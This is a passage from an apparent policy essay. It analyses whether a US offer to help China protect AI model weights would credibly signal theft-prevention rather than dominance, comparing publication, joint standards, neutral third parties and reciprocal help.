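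Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States aims to prevent theft and a 70 per cent chance that it seeks dominance. Suppose also that a government aiming to prevent theft would always make the offer, and one seeking dominance would make it half the time. In 100 such cases, 30 offers would come from governments aiming to prevent theft and 35 from governments seeking dominance. After an offer, China should therefore raise its estimate that the aim is to prevent theft from 30 per cent to 46 per cent (30 out of 65), but still think dominance is the more likely aim.

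A shift of 16 points might be enough, though. Patell and Guest note that the United States need not convince a rival completely, only keep its suspicion below the level at which it would start a preventive war. If China would attack American data centres only when it thought the United States was more than 60 per cent likely to be seeking dominance, the offer would prevent an attack by lowering China's estimate from 70 to 54 per cent. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the offer would not prevent an attack.

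China should also be careful about what it infers if no offer comes. Yoder argues that honest states often fail to reassure others because the available signals would hurt them too. A theft-averse president might decide that helping Chinese companies was not worth a quarrel with Congress. Suppose theft-averse governments made the offer 40 per cent of the time and dominance-seeking ones 20 per cent. An offer would still raise China's belief that the government was theft-averse from 30 to 46 per cent, because such a government would still be twice as likely to make one. The absence of an offer would lower that belief only from 30 to 24 per cent. American officials refused China's requests for nuclear locks largely because of secrecy, so that refusal was not much evidence of hostility either.

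### A route for spying

Chinese security officials would want to know what the American advisers could see. Suppose that, in the first version of the model, visits to Chinese data centres gave a dominance-seeking state intelligence worth 3. Its total would rise from −2 to 1, so it would make the offer to get that intelligence. Chinese officials would have a precedent for suspecting this, since Danny Stillman of Los Alamos passed everything he learned in China's weapons laboratories to American intelligence.

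Washington could answer the objection by replacing the visits with written methods and testing tools, which Chinese engineers could inspect and run without reporting the results. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the foreign plane before the flight or supply the plane itself. A Chinese developer could likewise insist on using its own equipment and staff. Without visits, the help would be less useful, because the Americans could not look for weak points themselves or check whether anyone had followed their advice.

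China would also have to believe that the protection kept Americans out. Chinese officials cannot see how much access American intelligence agencies have now, or how much those agencies would lose. If they suspected a backdoor, as Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks contained a kill switch, they would assume that the United States was giving up nothing.

This suspicion has some basis. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had worked to plant a weakness in an American encryption standard. The standard included a method for generating random numbers that anyone who knew its secret could predict. The American standards institute withdrew the method the following year. Cryptographers had been able to point out the possible weakness as early as 2007 because the method was public. Chinese experts could examine published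 advice in the same way, but would find it much harder to examine a sealed American device.

### Pressure to close Chinese models

An American government that wanted to help its own companies could present weight protection as responsible practice and then press China to stop publishing weights. If Chinese developers agreed, they would lose some foreign users, and American companies would face less competition. So a state that sought dominance would have one more reason to make the offer.

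But a state worried about theft might make the same request, to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists, so China could learn little about American motives from the request alone. The request would be more believable if Washington limited it to specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and applied the same rule to American open models.

The simplest way to avoid the suspicion is to offer help only with weights that a Chinese developer has already decided to keep secret, and to attach no conditions about publishing. The United States could also offer to help protect a model in the weeks before its public release. This would show that it was not trying to keep the model closed, but little else, because American spies would lose only a few weeks of access to weights they could soon download.

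### The comparison with chip controls

A programme of security advice would cost the United States very little compared with what its chip controls cost China. Bessent has also said that keeping the American lead in AI is of the utmost importance. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably see the advice as a token gesture. Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's offer to share missile defence in a similar way, by listing the ordinary machinery that Washington would not sell him. Spending more might not help. Patell and Guest warn that sums that look very large now could seem trivial to a country that had grown rich from powerful AI.

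Defenders of the offer can reply that chip controls show only that the United States wants to stay ahead, which it openly admits, and not what it would do with its lead. A government might restrict chips because it feared Chinese military AI, or because it wanted to hold China down permanently.

Yoder considers this kind of ambiguity one of the main barriers to reassurance, and gives an example in which the United States has to guess China's motives. China might want to control the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would have much more to fear from some of these motives than from others, and China has an incentive to claim a harmless one. Similarly, China cannot tell from the chip controls whether the United States is greedy or insecure, and an offer to share weight protection would not settle the question.

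Relaxing the controls on advanced chips would be a much bigger concession, but it would also help China train better models, so even a government that only wants to prevent theft might refuse. By Kydd's reasoning, neither offer is likely to distinguish the two kinds of state, because both would probably give general advice and both would probably withhold advanced chips. Licences to sell Chinese developers hardware that stores encryption keys but cannot train a model might fall between the two, if Chinese companies were willing to trust American hardware.

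### Wanting both security and dominance

A government can fear thieves and also want to dominate. In the model, a dominance-seeking state gains as much as a theft-averse one from keeping Chinese weights away from third parties, and it has more reason to guard its own weights because its lead lasts longer if nobody can steal them. Defences have served aggressive plans before. In 1936 the German foreign minister told an American diplomat that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could not march in, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The forts would make it easier for Germany to threaten its eastern neighbours.

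Even an offer that China fully believed would therefore leave the larger question open. Patell and Guest note that permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, stop an individual from firing a weapon without permission but do not restrain the armed forces as a whole. Weight protection can similarly stop a thief or a rogue employee from using a model, but the owner can still use it however they like. By helping to guard Chinese weights, the United States would show that it was willing to give up some access to Chinese models, but it would not limit what it could do with its own.

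The two countries would also be giving up different things. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers whether China would attack American AI projects to stop the United States from building superintelligence first. China might hold off if it expected to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing poorly guarded American weights even at a late stage. Stronger American security would take away that hope, though a shortage of chips might keep China from competing even with stolen weights. If both countries secured their models, China would lose the chance to steal the better ones, and American help in protecting China's own weights would not make up for that.

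American aims could also change, which Patell and Guest say undermines reassurance in two ways. A government that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently once they can't, and elections bring new people to power. The United States had the same difficulty judging China in the early 2000s. Yoder writes that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, to avoid opposition while its economy grew. American observers knew this, and the United States hedged.

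Help with weight protection has an advantage over a promise like Reagan's, because Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned even if a later president stopped the programme. This advantage would fade, since defences need updating, and a future American model that was very good at hacking might get past measures that keep out spies today.

China could also reduce the incentive to bluff. Yoder suggests that a state can keep up some limited opposition to a rising rival however the rival behaves, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. China could accept the help while making clear that it would keep developing its own chips and watching American AI projects. An American government that sought dominance would then gain less from bluffing, while one worried about theft would still get the safer Chinese weights it mainly wanted.

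### Four ways to make the offer

CSET sorts costly signals about AI by how and when the sender incurs the cost. A state can bind itself with a public commitment, sink money into something like a testing facility, take on continuing costs such as verification, or accept an upfront cost that it can partly recover later. Patell and Guest think a cost does little to reassure a rival if the state bears it however it later behaves, because an aggressive state expecting a large prize would bear it too. They are more hopeful about costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word.

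A public promise not to steal Chinese weights would constrain the United States only if someone would punish a president for breaking it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking reassurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all for breaking reassurances. A secret theft might also never be discovered. So how the help is designed probably matters more than any promise attached to it.

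| Design | Cost to the United States | Technical information revealed | Evidence about American aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Low | General methods, which attackers can read too | Very little, unless the methods keep out American spies |
| Joint standards | Years of negotiation, and possible lost access | Methods and some engineering judgement | Some, if American developers follow the same standard |
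| Neutral third party | Money, and reliance on outsiders | Weaknesses, to the third party | Some, because American advisers give up the chance to spy |
| Reciprocal help | Exposed weaknesses and a fight in Congress | Details of particular systems | Potentially the most, but mutual spying could obscure it |

Open publication is the easiest to start, because American companies and researchers already do it. That also makes it weak evidence of how the United States regards China. American developers need the guidance themselves, so a government seeking dominance would allow publication, as would one seeking only to prevent theft. Publishing methods good enough to defeat America's own intelligence agencies would be stronger evidence, because a government seeking dominance would prefer to keep those methods secret and give them only to American companies.

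A joint standard of the kind Bucknall and colleagues propose would be harder for American officials than publication, since they would have to negotiate it with companies they have accused of copying American models. It would also be better evidence if American developers had to follow it, because any flaw the United States had planted in it would then expose American weights too. China would have to check that American companies used the standard and had not secretly fixed any such flaw for themselves.

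A neutral third party could deal with the fear of spying. An institute in Singapore or Switzerland, for example, could test the defences of American and Chinese developers and give each developer only its own results. American advisers would have no access to Chinese developers' systems, so a government seeking dominance could not use the tests as cover for espionage. However, the institute would hold a list of weaknesses in the defences of many of the world's most valuable models. American and Chinese spies would want that list, and both governments would worry about whom the institute hired.

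A third country could also hold something valuable as a guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep a large number of AI chips abroad and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They call the idea speculative and note that a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back. The arrangement would be even harder to use as a guarantee against theft, because the host would need proof that weights had been stolen.

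The most far-reaching arrangement would be reciprocal help, with Chinese engineers testing American defences and American engineers testing Chinese ones. Each country would then be trusting its main suspected thief. An American government that wanted only to prevent theft would almost certainly refuse, so China could learn little about American motives from a refusal. If Washington did agree, Chinese officials might wonder whether it expected to learn more than it gave away.

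The two countries could start more narrowly by reporting flaws they find in software that both use. A government seeking dominance would lose more by giving up valuable flaws than one trying to prevent theft, and nobody would have to visit a data centre. Each side could begin with minor flaws and move on to more valuable ones if the other did the same, much as Kydd recommends. Neither could know how many flaws the other was keeping back, but Chinese engineers could test every flaw the Americans reported and judge how useful it would have been to a spy.
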